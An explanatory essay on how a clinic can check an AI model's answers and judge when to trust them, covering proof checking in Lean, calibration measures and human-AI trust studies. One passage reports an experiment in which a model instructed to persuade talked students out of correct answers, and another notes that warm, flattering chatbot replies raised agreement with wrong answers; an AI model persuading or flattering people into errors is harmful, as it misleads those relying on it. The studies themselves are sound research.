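The result also applies only to the kinds of questions in the sample. If 6 of the 60 answers were about children, finding no errors among them rules out only error rates above about 39% on questions about children. Staff can count only the errors they recognise. If their reference book is out of date and they can find only half of the errors with it, a limit of 5% on the errors they can see means a limit of 10% on all errors. Staff have to repeat the check when the company updates the assistant.

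### When the source doesn't matter

Sometimes a user can check an answer so thoroughly that it doesn't matter where it came from. Suppose a company announces that its AI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in computer science. The company publishes a proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can check every step.

The hypothesis concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether some assignment of yes or no to a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three of the variables. With *n* variables there are 2^*n* combinations to try. Some methods take fewer steps than trying them all, but according to the hypothesis, the number of steps must still grow exponentially with *n*.

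If the proof checker Lean accepts every step of a proof, a reader can accept the proof without trusting the company or its AI. The same file would be just as convincing from a known liar, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. The reader does have to trust Lean, but its core is small, and other people have written separate checkers. The reader also has to check that the proof has no gaps or extra assumptions, and Lean can list everything the proof depends on.

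It is harder to confirm that the formal statement means what people say it means. Suppose the author had measured the size of a problem by the length of the written formula instead of the number of variables. Each variable needs its own name, and more variables require longer names, so the formula's length grows faster than the number of variables. Even trying every combination would then take less than exponential time in that length. Lean would accept the theorem, and it would be true, but it would be irrelevant to the hypothesis. Someone who understands the subject therefore has to read the definitions, although that is much less work than reading the whole proof.

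A nurse faces the same division of work on a smaller scale. If the assistant calculates that an 18 kg child needs 270 mg of a drug, at 15 mg per kilogram, she can check the multiplication without trusting the assistant. But she has to look up whether 15 mg per kilogram is the right dose for that drug.

### What users can't check

Staff cannot test some of the company's claims. Suppose it promises not to keep the questions they type about patients. The answers look the same whether it keeps the questions or not, so they are not evidence either way (their likelihood ratio is 1). Staff could ask about an invented patient with an unusual name and see whether the name ever appears in an answer to someone else. If it did, that would show the company had broken its promise, but its absence would tell them little, because the company could store the questions without using them to train the assistant.

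The clinic also can't realistically check for rare failures. If the assistant makes a certain dangerous mistake once in 10,000 questions, the clinic would need to check about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it. At 50 answers a working day, that would take more than two years, and the company would probably have changed the assistant several times by then. For claims it can't check itself, the clinic has to depend on the contract and on outsiders with more access.

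### How to measure calibration

Users won't check every answer, even when they could, so it matters how well they guess which ones are right. Researchers ask people how confident they are in each answer and compare that confidence with how often the answers are correct. A person is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers she is 80% confident in are right, and the same holds at other confidence levels.

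*Expected calibration error* is a common measure. Researchers group answers by the confidence people gave them, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these differences, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a nurse gives 90% confidence to 60 answers, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 60% confidence to another 40, of which 24 (60%) are right. Her calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06.

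A person can have a low calibration error and still be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. Of those 100 answers, 72 were right, so a nurse who gave 72% confidence to every one would have a calibration error of zero but no idea which ones to look up. Researchers also measure *discrimination*, the chance that a person is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Discrimination matters more to the clinic because staff have to decide which answers to check.

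### How well people judge answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how 301 people in the United States judged answers from three models that are now old. Each participant read a model's answers to 40 questions, most with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible responses.

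| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| People, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| **Discrimination (higher is better)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
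| People, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the model's answer and its stated confidence.

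People paid attention when a model said it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if these words reflected the model's internal confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two matched. Both measures improved for all three models. The researchers chose the cut-offs between the three levels to get the best results from the same data, so the improvement in the table is somewhat inflated. But when they averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, people still did better than with ordinary explanations.

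Better judgment about the model didn't lead participants to better answers. They mostly lacked the knowledge to correct it. When they changed its answer to a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. A nurse could do more with the warning because she can look up the dose.

Words such as "probably" are also imprecise. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, showed people AI-written answers in seven languages and asked how likely the AI seemed to think each answer was correct. People gave a range for each answer, with an average width of 22 to 29 percentage points, depending on the language. Italian and Hindi speakers read the least certain phrases as more confident than speakers of most other languages did, while Japanese speakers read the most certain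 phrases as less confident. Some of these differences may come from the phrases themselves, which varied between languages. A clinic with staff from several countries would still do better with a plain instruction, such as "look this up before giving it".

### Learning from mistakes

Experience with an assistant might improve people's judgment, but only if they find out when it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. In the third, 420 students answered science and reasoning questions. Some then discussed five of their answers with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. For each of these students, it was either right about all of the first four questions or wrong about all four. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student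 was very sure of.

Among students who were shown the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that had always been right talked 67% out of their correct answer, and the one that had always been wrong talked 21% out of theirs. Among students who weren't shown the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%. That difference could easily be chance, so the assistant's record had no detectable effect on whether it persuaded these students.

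With feedback, students learned which assistant had been reliable, and a perfect record made its fifth answer more persuasive, but this didn't help them spot a wrong answer from it. Students could sometimes recognise false claims. In the first two experiments, when the assistant disagreed with them on the first question, where they felt confident, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. On questions where they were unsure, it was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong.

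The participants were students, and the model had instructions to persuade them, so the percentages won't carry over to a clinic. Nurses would probably still need feedback, because they often don't learn whether an answer was right.

### Too much trust and too little

People can also trust a chatbot too little. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, the chatbot gave each participant three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants who trusted chatbots more did better when its answers were right and worse when they were wrong. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer, which hurt their performance when the answer was right.

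Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mainly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. They were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm, using emojis and opening with "Amazing question!"

Making people more cautious can prevent some mistakes without improving their judgment of which answers to trust. Suppose an AI assistant gives a nurse 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a disclaimer makes her look up 25 at random. On average she catches 5 of the 20 wrong answers and accepts the other 15. If good warnings instead lead her to look up 25 answers that include 16 of the wrong ones, she accepts only 4 wrong answers for the same amount of work.

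Disclaimers seem mostly to make people rely less on AI advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment with 400 people that tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting based on the model's uncertainty about each word, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally didn't make people better at choosing when to rely on the advice. Some participants became more confident after relying on it badly.

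Matching the model's wording to its confidence worked better because it improved discrimination as well as calibration. Showing people the evidence can also help. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) asked people to choose the more trustworthy of two answers, one of which was objectively better. They chose the better one more often when they could see an explanation of its sources, its factual support or how much of the topic it covered, although clear writing and their own prior knowledge also swayed them. The review describes another experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas source citations were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. The citation result seems to conflict with the finding that even invented links increase trust, but both could hold if citations help people who inspect them and reassure those who don't.

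The clinic can provide its own feedback by spot-checking answers. Five checks a week would add up to 60 in twelve weeks. Staff should tell the nurse who used each answer whether it was right. They should keep checking after a long run without errors, because a good record would make staff less likely to doubt the next wrong answer.
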